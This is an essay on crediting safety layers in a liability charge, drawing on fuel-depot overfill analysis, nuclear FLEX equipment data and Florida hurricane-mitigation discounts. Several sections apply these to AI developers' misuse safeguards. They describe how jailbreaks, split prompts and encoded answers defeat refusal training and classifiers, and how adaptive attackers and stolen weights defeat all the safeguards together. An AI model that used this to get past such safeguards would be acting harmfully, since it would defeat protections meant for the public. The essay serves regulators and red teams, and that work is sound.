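The target is 0.1 explosions per million years, so the site needs a further layer that fails no more than once in about 220 demands. An analyst who looked only at the worst trigger would have allowed one failure in 60. The gauge fails during filling 18 times less often than operators choose the wrong tank, but it adds more than half as much risk, because its own alarm can't warn anyone when the gauge sticks.

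### What earns credit

The rules come from a group of industry, union and government representatives, the Process Safety Leadership Group (2009), in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. A layer has to pass three tests:

- *Effective.* It must detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time, without help from another layer. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, shortens this to "detect – think – do". An alarm is only part of a layer, because someone has to hear it, know how to respond and have a working valve to close.
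- *Independent.* In the simplest version of the method, it can't share any component with the trigger or with another layer. A company can argue that two layers are independent enough despite a shared part, but it has to analyze how each part could fail.
- *Auditable.* The site must be able to show, through tests and records, that the layer still works.

Written procedures get no credit by themselves, because they can't detect a rising fuel level or close a valve. If a procedure makes operators more reliable, the analyst has already counted that in their error rate. A similar rule for AI would deny separate credit to many safeguards that exist only on paper.

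The third test also affects the size of the credit. For equipment with hidden faults, Chambers gives the average probability of failure on demand as the yearly failure rate times half the interval between tests. A switch that fails once in ten years on average and is tested yearly has a 5% probability of failing on demand. With monthly tests, this falls to 0.4%. The formula assumes that the tester leaves the switch working, which wasn't true at Buncefield.

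A company's ordinary control system, which includes the gauge, its alarms and the operators who use them, can earn credit for at most a tenfold reduction in risk as a protective layer. When the system's failure is the trigger for an accident, the analyst must assume at least one dangerous failure about every 11 years. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies this limit even if the site's own records look better. One reason is that staff may make small changes to hardware or software without the reassessment that a dedicated safety system would get. A company can claim more if it designs and runs the whole system to a stricter international standard. A similar rule seems sensible for a risk charge, because it would limit doubtful claims while giving developers a way to earn more credit.

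### When layers fail together

Suppose three layers each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or once in 1,000 demands. Now suppose that one time in a hundred a shared cause, such as a power cut or a contractor's mistake, disables all of them. The chance that nothing works becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

This is about one in 91, or 11 times the probability if the layers were independent. On a gross risk of $100 million a year, the residual risk rises from $100,000 to $1.1 million. Nearly all of the $1.1 million comes from the shared cause, so adding similar layers hardly helps. A fourth layer exposed to the same cause would cut the remaining risk by 8%, whereas a developer that assumed independence would claim 90%. Making the shared cause half as likely would cut the risk by 45%.

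Engineers call these common-cause failures and often describe them with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. In the example it is roughly 10%. According to the textbook *Risk Assessment*, an international safety standard suggests this model for calculating the probability of failure on demand. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) derives beta factors from operating experience in the petroleum industry. An AI regulator would have to begin with guesses, which should probably be high.

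### What companies submitted

HSE's laboratory reviewed the fuel industry's early attempts to use the method in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009). The reviewers received 15 studies and examined seven in detail. They worked only from the documents and accepted the companies' descriptions of their sites without checking them.

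The most common problem, found in all 15, was that companies copied failure rates from a standard's tables without showing that they fitted the site. One company's figures imply that something would trigger an overfill of its ethanol tank 0.0002 times a year, while another's imply almost 12 triggers a year for a gasoline tank. The second tank received about 14 times as many deliveries, but its rate per delivery was still more than 3,000 times higher. Part of the gap arises because the first company's figure already allowed for some of its checks. But that company had also split each mistake into several steps and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, and the reviewers thought the result was too low.

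Many studies failed to show that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller served more than one layer. Some companies counted low staffing twice, first to argue that few people would be near an explosion and then to argue that it was unlikely to kill anyone. Another company claimed a fivefold reduction in risk for staff training and a further twofold reduction for its fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers suggested removing both reductions. Only one study included a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and it varied only one number.

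Even so, 11 of the 15 studies recommended a new or upgraded shutoff system built to the stricter standard. The reviewers thought this was a good position, given the problems they had found. Consultants had written most of the studies, and their clients did not face a risk charge, which would have given them an incentive to overcount layers.

After the group published its rules, the regulators asked for new studies from the 50 UK sites with similar tanks. In *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application*, Chambers and Pearson (2011) found more supporting evidence than before, but many of the same mistakes. Some companies claimed credit for a gauge's alarm in scenarios where the gauge itself had failed, as it did at Buncefield. One engineer didn't know where the company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them.

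In another study, one operator read the gauge and a second measured the level by hand. The company assumed that each would make a mistake once in 1,000 times, and multiplied the two to get a one in a million chance that both would. HSE's specialists consider even one in 1,000 very low for an operator, and people who work together are likely to make related mistakes. If the second operator missed just one in ten of the first one's errors, the combined figure would be one in 10,000, which is 100 times the company's estimate.

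HSE has become strict about such claims. According to Chambers, HSE refuses to credit an operator's action as a separate layer if the operator has to use another layer's equipment to stop the flow, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. The ship example in Chambers's later paper seems to break the first of these rules, because the second operator stops the flow by setting off the automatic shutoff. Without credit for that operator's check, the estimated risk would be ten times higher. A regulator should expect developers to make the same mistake, since a specialist seems to have made it in a teaching example.

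The Process Safety Leadership Group suggests asking, for any second check, why the checker would notice a mistake that the person who made it did not. A checker who asks a colleague which valve to inspect may correctly confirm that the wrong valve is closed. The first person may also take less care, knowing that someone will check.

The regulators did not rely on these calculations alone. The UK Government's *The Buncefield Investigation* (2008) reports that they agreed with the industry on a minimum reliability for overfill protection and required sites to move to automatic shutdown. Explosions like Buncefield are too rare for accident records to show how much safer this made the depots, but inspectors can at least test an automatic shutoff, because it is a physical device.

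### Counting an AI developer's safeguards

Suppose an AI developer has four safeguards against misuse. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters users' requests with an input classifier, filters the model's answers with an output classifier, and bans the accounts of people who misuse it. In tests, each of the first three stops 90% of attacks on its own. The developer multiplies the three failure rates and claims that only one attack in 1,000 gets through.

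| Safeguard | What makes it a complete layer | Causes of failure it may share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | The model recognizes a harmful request and declines | Disguised requests that also fool the input classifier |
| Input classifier | It blocks the request as well as flagging it | Disguised requests; gaps in the developer's list of dangerous topics |
| Output classifier | It blocks the answer before the user can read it | Answers in code; the same gaps in the list |
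| Account bans | They remove the user and keep them from returning | Anything that stops the classifiers from noticing misuse |

Refusal training and the input classifier both act on the user's prompt, so both may miss a dangerous question that an attacker splits into innocent-looking parts. The output classifier checks the model's answer instead, so it is more plausibly a separate layer, unless the attacker also gets the model to encode its answer. If the developer trained both classifiers on the same list of dangerous topics, both will miss anything not on it, just as the checker who asks which valve to inspect will miss a fault if told the wrong valve.

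Account bans are the weakest candidate for separate credit. If they depend on the classifiers to flag misuse, they add nothing against a jailbreak that the classifiers miss, just as the alarms at Buncefield were useless once the gauge stuck. Bans do slow down someone who fails repeatedly while searching for a jailbreak, and the regulator could credit them for that. They would also deserve more credit if the developer had another way to detect misuse, such as tips from other companies.

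A regulator can measure this kind of dependence directly. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks and the model refuses 900. If the input classifier stops 90 of the remaining 100, the two safeguards are about as independent as the developer assumed, and together they stop 99% of the attacks. If it stops only 40, the two safeguards together stop 94%, and six times as many attacks get through.

Some shared causes of failure won't appear in such a test. One wrong setting could turn off both classifiers for a whole group of customers. Theft of the model's weights would defeat all four safeguards.

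The reason for the ceiling on ordinary control systems applies strongly here, because developers change their models and filters often. If a regulator counted all four safeguards as one layer and capped it at a tenfold reduction, the credit would be at most 90%. On a $100 million charge, the developer would owe at least $10 million instead of the $100,000 it calculated. The developer could earn more credit with a filter that a separate team built from different data and retested after every change. But the tenfold limit is a convention for industrial equipment, and the right limit for AI could be lower.

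### Attackers adapt and valves do not

A valve's probability of failure on demand is meaningful because demands on the valve are no more likely when it is broken. An attacker, however, looks for weaknesses and can try again. If a filter misses one in ten versions of a request at random, someone who tries ten versions has a 65% chance of success. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all the safeguards, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance, and software can make that many with little effort. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they should succeed more often than this.

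Attackers can also choose when to attack. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak twice a year, and the developer takes half a month to fix each one. The safeguards are then down for one month in twelve, and a valve that was out of service that often would earn a credit of about 92%. But if news of the jailbreaks draws half of the year's attacks into those two periods, the safeguards fail against half of the attacks, and the credit should be no more than 50%. A jailbreak also affects every copy of a model at once, whereas a stuck gauge endangers one tank.

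Even the process industry now plans for deliberate attacks as well as accidental failures. Purewal (2017) notes that the second edition of the industry's main safety standard has specific requirements for cybersecurity threats.

The three tests still help a regulator decide whether a safeguard deserves separate credit, because they don't assume that failures are random. The multiplication does assume this, so it is a poor way to set the credit for safeguards against people. A red team that attacks all the safeguards together, with time to adapt, can measure their combined strength without assuming that they fail independently.

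## Nuclear plants: crediting emergency equipment with little failure data

US nuclear plants have had to estimate how often a new class of emergency equipment would fail from almost no data, whereas the companies that analyzed fuel tanks could copy failure rates from published tables. In 2011 a tsunami cut off power and cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The next year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered US plants to prepare for a similar loss, and they bought portable generators, pumps and air compressors that staff can move into place and connect. The industry calls this approach FLEX, short for diverse and flexible coping strategies.

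A plant's risk model lists the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and estimates how often each would happen. Crediting FLEX equipment means adding it to the model as something else that would have to fail before the core is damaged. Suppose a sequence would damage the core once in 100,000 years, but staff could try to stop it with a portable generator and would fail one time in ten. The estimate then falls to once in a million years. The credit for that sequence is 90%, or one minus the 10% chance of failure.

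Plants often don't have to include the equipment in their models, but according to EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, many see an advantage in doing so. According to NRC's *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning Treatment of FLEX* (2020), the agency takes the equipment into account when a plant asks to keep an installed generator out of service for longer, change its license, or depart briefly from a requirement. It may also rate an inspector's finding as less serious. These benefits give plants more freedom to operate but don't lower their liability premiums.

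The credit also brings an obligation to maintain the equipment. If poor maintenance causes a total loss of the FLEX function, the NRC rates the violation by the calculated increase in the plant's risk. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the agency to suspend this change to its inspection rules, arguing that it would discourage plants from using the equipment more widely. The NRC made the change anyway, but gave partial losses the mildest rating. Suspending an AI developer's credit while a jailbreak works would follow the same principle.

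### The proposal to assume one failure in ten

In 2015 industry analysts proposed a shortcut of assuming a 10% chance that staff would fail to deploy the equipment and a 10% chance that any one set of equipment would fail. A plant with a spare set could assume a 1% chance of equipment failure, which the analysts called conservative.

In December, the NRC's risk specialists replied in *NRR\DRA PRA Licensing Branch Comments on Industry White Papers for Crediting FLEX* (2015). They wrote that the 10% figure for human error was "not supported by any analyses or data". They wanted equipment figures based on tests, and pointed out that the 1% figure seemed to ignore common-cause failures, the problem that undermined layers of protection at fuel depots.

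The NRC staff also objected to how the industry analysts treated weather. The analysts assumed bad conditions were random, so that plant staff would rarely need the equipment on a day when they struggled to move it. That may be true when a fault inside the plant causes the emergency, but a flood that cuts off power may also block the road from the storage building. The analysts would have doubled the failure probability in bad conditions, and the NRC staff replied that the job might then be impossible. AI safeguards could have the same weakness if, for example, an intruder who steals a model also disables the tools that staff would use to respond.

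The staff accepted that a single cautious value might be enough for a narrow or temporary decision, such as rating an inspection finding, but wanted a full analysis before a plant changed its license. A regulator could likewise give new AI safeguards a small default credit until test results are available, although that credit could also be too generous, as the 10% was for some of the equipment.

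### Counting failures and counting tests

The first attempt to collect data produced little. EPRI's database of FLEX maintenance was originally meant to improve maintenance schedules. Presley (2017), in *Modeling of Portable Mitigation Equipment in PRA*, reported that plants seemed to be leaving out successful tests, and that most of the recorded failures came from two national support centers with unusual equipment. It was too early to calculate industry-wide failure rates.

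An association of reactor owners, the PWR Owners Group, took over in 2017 and gave the NRC a draft analysis in March 2020. NRC's *Regulatory Audit Summary* (2020) reports that the draft did not explicitly define a failure. Some generators with flat batteries had passed because jumper cables were available, but nobody seemed to have verified that plants required the cables to stay with the generators. The NRC's auditors asked whether every scheduled test had started the machine, and whether plants had counted one start twice because it satisfied both a monthly and an annual requirement. They also worried that some generators had run without a load, which could hide faults in the cooling system.

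The final version is Degonish (2022), in *FLEX Equipment Data Collection and Analysis*, which covers 99 plants. The draft's figures appear in a review that Idaho National Laboratory carried out for the NRC, Gentillon, Atwood and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Weakly Informed Priors for FLEX Data*. For portable diesel generators, the two versions compare as follows:

| | Draft | Final version |
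| --- | --- | --- |
| Test starts | 2,549 | 1,549 |
| Failures to start | 70 | 67 |
| Failures per 100 starts | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Hours of running | 4,270 | 937 |
| Failures while running | 13 | 9 |
| Failures per 1,000 hours | 3.0 | 9.6 |

The owners' analysts removed 39% of the starts and 78% of the running time, while the number of failures hardly changed. The estimated rate of failures to start therefore rose by more than half, and the rate of failures while running tripled. Even the final counts are partly guesses. Where a plant did not report its running time, the analysts assumed half an hour or an hour per test, and they calculated the number of starts from maintenance schedules.

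The larger error here was in the number of tests, though auditors naturally look for hidden failures. A developer could easily make the same error with AI safeguards. It could report every failure honestly and still halve its failure rate by submitting each test prompt twice with slightly different wording.

### Borrowing a record from installed equipment

The draft divided the equipment into 16 categories and estimated two failure rates for each, one for starting and one for running. Montecalvo (2020), in *NRC's audit results for the PWROG's FLEX OpE data collection and analysis*, reports that 11 of these 32 estimates were based on weak operating experience, meaning fewer than 50 starts or 100 hours of running. Those 11 estimates covered 54 of 582 items, about 9%.

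The draft handled these cases with Bayesian updating, which combines an initial estimate, called a prior, with new data. For a safeguard that either works or fails, a prior acts like a record of imaginary tests. If the prior is worth *a* failures in *m* tests, and the real record is *f* failures in *n* tests, then:

mean failure probability = (*a* + *f*) ÷ (*m* + *n*)

The *Jeffreys prior* is a standard choice for analysts who want to assume very little. It has the same effect as adding one test and half a failure to the data, so after *f* failures in *n* tests, the mean estimate of the failure probability is (*f* + 0.5) ÷ (*n* + 1). Real results soon outweigh the prior.

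For the categories with little data, the owners' analysts based the prior on similar permanently installed equipment. They multiplied the installed equipment's failure rate by four, because portable equipment might be less reliable, and widened the range of plausible values. Then they updated the result with the available FLEX data.

Low-voltage diesel generators show how much the borrowed record could matter. They had failed to start twice in 27 attempts. Installed generators fail to start about 0.29% of the time, so the prior had a mean of about 1.15%. The published result implies that this prior carried as much weight as roughly 1.2 failures in 108 tests, four times as many tests as in the real record. The combined estimate was 2.4%, although the generators had failed 7.4% of the time. The Jeffreys prior would have given 8.9%. For one category of pump, the draft estimated a 0.87% chance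 of failing to start, although the data included no pumps or tests in that category.

Gentillon and colleagues called the borrowed priors deficient for use in risk assessments. They accepted adjusting a related record in principle, but nobody had checked whether four was the right multiplier. They suggested checking it in categories with plenty of FLEX data. The multiplier fitted the draft's figures poorly. Medium-voltage diesel generators failed to start at 11 times the rate for installed equipment, and high-voltage turbine generators at a fifth of that rate.

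The owners' analysts had also adjusted the width of the prior after seeing the final answer, until its range looked reasonable, but a prior has to be independent of the data that will update it. A calculation error made the four priors for failure to start narrower than the analysts intended, which gave the borrowed records too much weight. The Jeffreys prior usually produced higher failure estimates than the priors based on borrowed records, so the borrowing helped plants that wanted credit.

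A regulator will face this choice whenever a developer replaces a well-tested filter with a new one. The regulator could reasonably count part of the old filter's record, but it should decide how many tests that record is worth before anyone tests the new filter. Otherwise the developer can wait for the new results and argue for giving the old record more weight if they are bad and less if they are good.

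The auditors suggested grouping the equipment differently, and the owners' group merged the categories into five. Each category then had enough data to make borrowed priors unnecessary. But merging still borrows data from other types of equipment. The final estimate for all portable diesel generators is 4.35%, and 94% of the starts used to calculate it came from medium-voltage models, so the estimate for a plant with a low-voltage generator is based mostly on medium-voltage records.

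### How portable equipment compared

Montecalvo told an industry meeting in 2020 that most portable equipment failed more often than similar installed equipment. Portable diesel generators, Montecalvo said, failed to start three times as often as installed ones and failed while running five times as often. These ratios roughly match the draft's ratios for high-voltage generators, but the draft covered only nine of those. In the final data, portable diesel generators as a group failed to start about 15 times as often as installed ones.

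Failures while running matter more in a long emergency. In *FLEX Equipment Reliability Data* (Linthicum and Powell), the owners' group multiplied the hourly rates by 24 and got values from about 0.25 for diesel generators to 0.68 for air compressors. These are expected numbers of failures, and the corresponding probabilities of failure over 24 hours are about 22% and 49%. A diesel generator would have about a 25% chance of not starting or breaking down within a day. Two independent generators would both fail about 6% of the time, six times the 1% that industry analysts had called conservative.

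Linthicum and Powell attribute the high rates of failure while running to a few failures in very few hours, and hope the rates will fall as plants fix early problems. They may be right, since the generators' test runs averaged 36 minutes, far short of the 24 hours being estimated, and equipment often has more faults when it is new. Degonish also counted some failures that staff could have fixed within 15 minutes. But runs without a load would have made the equipment look more reliable than it was.

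In June 2020 the NRC auditors concluded that the data would provide "a robust basis" for failure probabilities if the owners' group dealt with their concerns. One concern was that the group had not analyzed common-cause failures, though it said it might do so later. The agency gave some credit in the meantime. By that December it had included FLEX in all its own plant risk models, though the numbers were still disputed.

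### The people who have to use the equipment

A portable generator provides no power until someone decides to use it, tows it into position and connects it. To replace the unsupported 10%, the NRC had six experts, three of its own and three from industry, estimate in 2018 how often people would fail at each step. *Applying HRA to FLEX* (Xing, Kichline and colleagues, 2020) reports the results.

In one scenario, the power failed on a sunny day, with no damage to the site and plenty of time. The experts still estimated an average 5.2% chance (range 1.6% to 10%) that the plant would fail at the first step, deciding to use the generator. Managers might be too busy trying to repair the installed generators. If the average estimate is right, buying a spare helps less than it seems. Counting only failures to decide and to start, one portable generator would fail 9.3% of the time. A second, independent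 generator would lower this to 5.4%, and adding more could not bring it below 5.2%.

The experts thought error rates would be high because staff trained only every few years, sometimes without handling the equipment, and had never faced such an emergency. Plants had also tested their plans with a freshly trained "A team", which might not represent the people on duty years later. The experts said they would lower their estimates if plants moved FLEX into their formal training program. A credit that depends on training could therefore make plants somewhat safer, even though the NRC had already ordered them to have the equipment.

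*Applying HRA to FLEX* (Cooper and Franklin, 2020) describes a second study, in which NRC and industry analysts visited two plants and applied a new method to more detailed scenarios. By then plants had improved their FLEX programs. The analysts' estimates generally agreed within a factor of ten, which is respectable for rare human errors but would be a wide margin for a charge. If one analyst put the failure probability at 1% and another at 10%, a developer with a $100 million gross charge would owe $1 million under the first estimate and $10 million under the second.

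Cooper and Franklin also conclude that a plant using FLEX equipment as a backup in ordinary emergencies should get no credit for the human action unless its procedures clearly specify when staff should deploy the equipment. This is consistent with the rule for fuel depots, where a written procedure earns no credit by itself, because here the procedure is a condition for crediting the people who follow it.

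Many AI safeguards depend on people in the same way. An analyst has to read an alert about misuse, believe it and block the account. This step can fail: Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks. If a monitor flags 99% of dangerous conversations and staff act correctly on 90% of the flags, the safeguard stops 89% of those conversations. Improving the monitor to 99.9% would raise this only to 90%. A regulator could measure how staff respond through unannounced drills, planting realistic misuse at random hours and recording what the people on duty do. A demonstration by the team that built the monitor would be like testing the "A team", and may not show how the usual staff would perform.

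### What a few clean tests support

Suppose a developer has tested a safeguard 20 times without a failure. With the Jeffreys prior, the mean failure probability is 0.5 ÷ 21, or about 2.4%. This table assumes that the whole gross risk remains whenever the safeguard fails, and that the gross charge is $100 million:

| Tests | Failures | Mean failure probability | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 8.3% | $8.3 million |
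| 20 | 0 | 2.4% | $2.4 million |
| 20 | 1 | 7.1% | $7.1 million |
| 100 | 0 | 0.5% | $0.5 million |
| 499 | 0 | 0.1% | $0.1 million |

Supporting a claim that the safeguard fails only once in 1,000 times therefore takes about 500 tests with no failures, or about 1,500 with one failure. A developer with one failure in 20 tests saves $4.8 million if it explains that failure away, perhaps as a mistake by the tester. The regulator should define what counts as a failure before testing starts, as the NRC's auditors wanted.

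The true failure probability may also be far from the mean. After 20 clean tests, there is still a 5% chance that it is above about 9%. The mean also depends on the prior. Another common prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, gives 4.5% instead of 2.4%. More clean tests lower both estimates, but the first stays about twice the second. The regulator should choose one prior and use it for every developer.

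### Why attacks are not like engine starts

This calculation assumes that every test has the same, independent chance of failure, and that real demands will resemble the tests. Gentillon and colleagues noted that tests of FLEX equipment had to stress it as a real emergency would. Such tests are difficult but possible, because a generator's load doesn't change in response to the last test.

Tests of AI safeguards are often far from independent. If a red team writes 25 versions of each of 20 attacks and the filter blocks them all, the developer can report 500 tests without a failure and claim a failure probability of 0.1%. But if the filter detects what the versions of each attack have in common, the evidence is closer to 20 tests, which would give a failure probability of 2.4%.

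Unlike valve faults, attackers seek out weaknesses, so a filter that fails against 2% of known attack methods may fail almost every time once attackers learn which methods work.

The two cases also differ in how to treat failures that have been fixed. Degonish suggests that later versions of the FLEX data might leave out early failures that don't represent long-term reliability. This can be sensible for a generator, since nobody is looking for the next weak part after one is repaired. If an AI developer fixes each jailbreak, reruns the old attacks and finds that they all fail, that shows only that the fixes work. The earlier failures are still evidence of how easily someone can find a new jailbreak, so the regulator should keep them in the record.

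It would make more sense to count a whole campaign as one test, in which a skilled person with a real attacker's time and tools spends a month trying to defeat the safeguards in any way they like. If twenty different people all failed, that would be reasonable evidence that the next such person has only a small chance of succeeding. At 160 hours each and $200 an hour, the twenty campaigns would cost $640,000. Supporting a claimed failure probability of one in 1,000 would take another 479 campaigns, which would cost $15.3 million and lower the charge by only $2.3 million, so a developer would have no financial reason to pay for them. A regulator should be skeptical of any failure probability far below 1% for a safeguard against people. It should also restart the count when the credit expires, which would happen after a new model version or a new kind of attack.

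## Florida homes: insurance discounts for storm protection

Florida gives credit for simpler safeguards than an emergency generator, such as metal straps that tie a roof to the walls. An inspector can see, count and photograph them, and hurricanes are frequent enough to test them. State law requires insurers to offer "actuarially reasonable" discounts for features shown to reduce wind damage (Florida Senate, *Residential property insurance; rate filings*, 2025). This means the discount should match the expected reduction in claims, just as a regulator should set *c* to the expected value of *r*.

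### How a roof strap becomes a discount

The discounts come from a computer model by the engineering firm Applied Research Associates. The firm's latest study, from 2024, appears in the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2025). The engineers design a virtual house with a particular roof, nails and windows, and expose it to 500,000 simulated years of hurricanes. Throughout each storm, the model compares the wind's force on each part of the house with that part's strength, which comes from laboratory tests or engineering calculations, and the part fails if the force is too great. If a window fails, wind gets in and pushes up on the roof, which can double the load and cause further failures. The model then estimates the repair costs much as an insurance adjuster would.

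The result is a loss relativity:

loss relativity = average yearly loss for this house ÷ average yearly loss for a reference house

Both losses are per dollar of building value. If the reference is the weakest house, the discount on the wind premium is one minus the relativity. The 2024 study gives these figures for a two-story house with a low gable roof, new shingles and a well-nailed roof deck, in wooded terrain in the part of Florida most exposed to hurricanes:

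| How the roof is attached to the walls | Loss relativity |
| --- | --- |
| Nails driven in at an angle | 0.69 |
| Metal clips | 0.35 |
| Metal straps that wrap over the roof frame | 0.27 |
| The same straps, plus hurricane shutters | 0.22 |

Clips halve the expected loss compared with nails. Roof shape matters about as much. In a different terrain in the same region, a house with a hip roof, which slopes down on all four sides, has 53% of the expected loss of a comparable house with a gable roof.

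The state's discount table of October 2006 sets a discount for each combination of features instead of adding up separate discounts. On the weakest house in one type of terrain, clips alone earn 35% and hurricane shutters alone earn 44%, but the two together earn 50%. Treating them as independent layers would have given 64%. Other features reinforce each other. Better nailing of the roof deck earns 9% alone, but 58% with clips, because a firmly nailed deck is of little use if the whole roof lifts off. A regulator would need a model of how AI safeguards fail together to write such a table for them.

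### Who pays the inspector

To get the discount, a homeowner books and pays for an inspection, and the inspector fills in a standard state form. The form is strict in principle. The weakest roof-to-wall connection determines the credit for all the connections, and a house with even one unprotected window gets no credit for shutters. An inspector who can't get into the attic has to mark the roof's attachments as unknown, which earns no credit.

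In 2009 an inspection cost about $150. Wind credits at Citizens, the state-backed company that is Florida's largest property insurer, saved 400,000 policyholders $700 million, an average of $1,750 each. Homeowners therefore had reason to prefer a generous inspector, and a strict one could expect fewer referrals. The insurer paid for false credits but wasn't present at the inspection.

That year, an association of insurance agents reported widespread abuse. Insurance Journal's *Florida Agents Say Home Mitigation Effort Is Riddled with Fraud* describes a company that sold pre-signed blank forms and inspectors who assessed houses by driving past them. Some inspection companies gave agents a $25 gift card for each inspection, and some promised homeowners that their insurance savings would cover the fee. Insurers told the association that 55% to 80% of inspections might contain errors.

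The association also reported misconduct by insurers. It said that one online insurer had applied false credits to as many as 35,000 policies, and that another had asked an inspection company for kickbacks. An insurer competing for customers may tolerate a false discount, at least until the next hurricane. A government that wants AI developers to stay in the country might be similarly lenient about credits for safeguards.

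### What the re-inspections found

In October 2009, Citizens' board approved a check of 500 homes "chosen at random", according to Insurance Journal. The results Citizens discussed in 2010 covered 1,500 homes. Radey Law's *Citizens Provides Reinspection Results* reports that the new inspections changed the data for 90% of the policies and the premium for 75%. Premiums needed to rise on 958 homes and fall on 176. Error rates were at least 40% for roof coverings, roof decks, roof-to-wall connections and window protection.

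Radey Law does not say how Citizens chose the 1,500 homes, or whether those homes included the random 500. If the sample was random, about 64% of all such homes were paying too little, give or take 2.5 percentage points. If Citizens started with suspicious forms, the true share could be much lower.

Later inspections make it unlikely that the sample was badly unrepresentative. By July 2012 Citizens had inspected more than 247,000 homes, and Insurance Journal reports that 74% of the inspections led to higher premiums. If 400,000 policyholders still had credits and Citizens had inspected each home only once, at least 46% of those policyholders had too large a credit, even if every unchecked form was correct. But the standards had become stricter in the meantime, so some of those credits had been valid when the inspector signed the form.

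The 1,500 inspections cost $185,000 and raised yearly premiums by a net $793,000, more than four dollars for every dollar spent. A regulator would have an even stronger reason to inspect AI developers. If a credit saved a developer $40 million a year, a $1 million inspection would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 40 chance of exposing a worthless safeguard.

### Fraud, mistakes and changing rules

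Re-inspections led to more than five times as many premium increases as decreases, whereas careless inspectors should make mistakes in both directions. Fraud could explain the imbalance, but so could re-inspectors withdrawing credits whenever the paperwork is missing, even if the home has the feature. The imbalance may also arise because homes with several credits have more to lose than to gain.

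Koedel (2011), who worked for a company that had re-inspected over 50,000 homes for 15 insurers, divided the results into three roughly equal groups:

- In a third of the homes, the credits were essentially right.
- Another third had smaller discrepancies, such as a missing document for a roof, an overlooked window or a change in the form's rules. Some of these homeowners were owed an additional credit.
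- The rest had several unwarranted credits, sometimes five or six on one house. Koedel often could not tell whether the first inspector had ever visited.

This suggests that no more than about a third of the forms were made up outright, though incompetence could produce some of the same results. Koedel's company sold re-inspections, so it had an interest in finding errors, but its figures broadly agree with those from Citizens.

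Some of the trouble came from the form, which Florida changed twice in two years. A roof strap now needed three nails to earn credit instead of two. A house whose roof was half flat had once qualified for a credit, but the new limit was 10%. A homeowner could therefore lose a discount even though the first inspector had been accurate and the house had not changed. An AI regulator that tightens its tests will also withdraw credits from developers that did nothing wrong, so it should record why each credit changed.

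### How Florida repaired the system

Florida has since added several protections. The Florida Senate's *Notice of premium discounts for hurricane loss mitigation* (2024) contains most of them, and the inspection form and the law on discounts contain the others:

| Problem | Remedy | Remaining weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors who never visited | A named, licensed inspector must go in person or, in some cases, send an employee, and provide photographs | Some features are hidden under the roof covering |
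| Payments for referrals | Inspectors may not reward insurance agents | The homeowner still chooses and pays the inspector |
| False forms | Licensing boards can fine inspectors for gross negligence as well as lies, and knowingly submitting a false form to get a discount is a crime | Someone has to find the false form first |
| Insurers that accepted any form | An insurer may order an independent check at its own expense | Citizens can't re-inspect a house during the form's term if a program it approved has already verified the form, unless the structure changes |
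| Old inspections | A form lasts at most five years, and less if the structure changes | A roof can weaken considerably in that time |
| Old discount tables | The regulator must review the features and discounts every five years | A review doesn't change the discounts until the regulator adopts new tables |

The 2024 study shows how much the age of a roof matters. Earlier studies had rated shingles that met the modern building code as if they were new. The house in the first table, with straps but no shutters, has a relativity of 0.27 when its shingles are less than six years old, 0.44 when they are six to 13, and 0.54 after that. The fair discount falls from 73% to 46% even if the owner removes none of the protection. Insurance claims showed a similar pattern, and the engineers concluded that any credit for a new roof should mostly disappear within six years.

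A waterproof barrier under the shingles prevents most of this decline. With one, the same house has a relativity of 0.31 even when its shingles are old. The barrier matters more than any other feature on an old roof, but it is among the hardest to verify because an inspector usually can't see it once the roof is finished.

Florida introduced a new inspection form in April 2026. According to Citizens Property Insurance's *Wind Loss Mitigation Guide* (2026), inspectors must now record the year the roof was installed as well as its permit or product approval. A damaged window or door now disqualifies a house from the credit for protected openings. Inspectors also record the slope of the roof and the region, both of which affect losses in the 2024 study. However, according to the guide, the slope doesn't change the discount, and Citizens' computer systems have no field for the region. The Florida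 Office of Insurance Regulation's *Wind Mitigation Resources*, a page that seems to predate the new form, still listed the discount tables of October 2006, with updates pending. Florida evidently improved its data collection faster than it changed its discounts. A similar delay in a charge on AI developers would benefit any developer whose credit is too generous.

### The backlash when credits were withdrawn

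By July 2012, Citizens' inspections had raised premiums by a total of $154 million a year, and some homeowners' premiums had risen by thousands of dollars. Critics accused the company of running the inspections to make money. Citizens was also trying to reduce the number of homes it insured, which made its motives look worse.

That August, the company's president, Barry Gilway, said Citizens would no longer immediately withdraw credits from homeowners who disputed the findings or promised to make improvements. It would also offer a free second inspection. Gilway acknowledged that most policyholders hadn't known they could challenge the result. But Citizens refused to refund policyholders who had already paid more, even if they later won their dispute.

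Citizens had accepted the forms for years, so homeowners saw the correction as a price increase, and opposition was almost inevitable. A regulator could avoid some of this opposition by making every AI credit provisional until an inspection and giving it an end date from the start. It should also refund a developer that wins an appeal. Developers would be more formidable opponents than homeowners, because there are few of them and each could have tens of millions of dollars at stake.

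### Whether the credited features reduced losses

The 2024 study compared the model with claims from Hurricanes Irma, Michael, Ian and Idalia. For single-family homes, the engineers had 143,731 claims worth $5.26 billion, along with records of insured homes that had no claim. Houses with hip roofs lost less than those with gable or flat roofs, especially in winds above 100 miles per hour. Houses finished in 2008 or later, under a stricter building code, had much lower losses than older ones.

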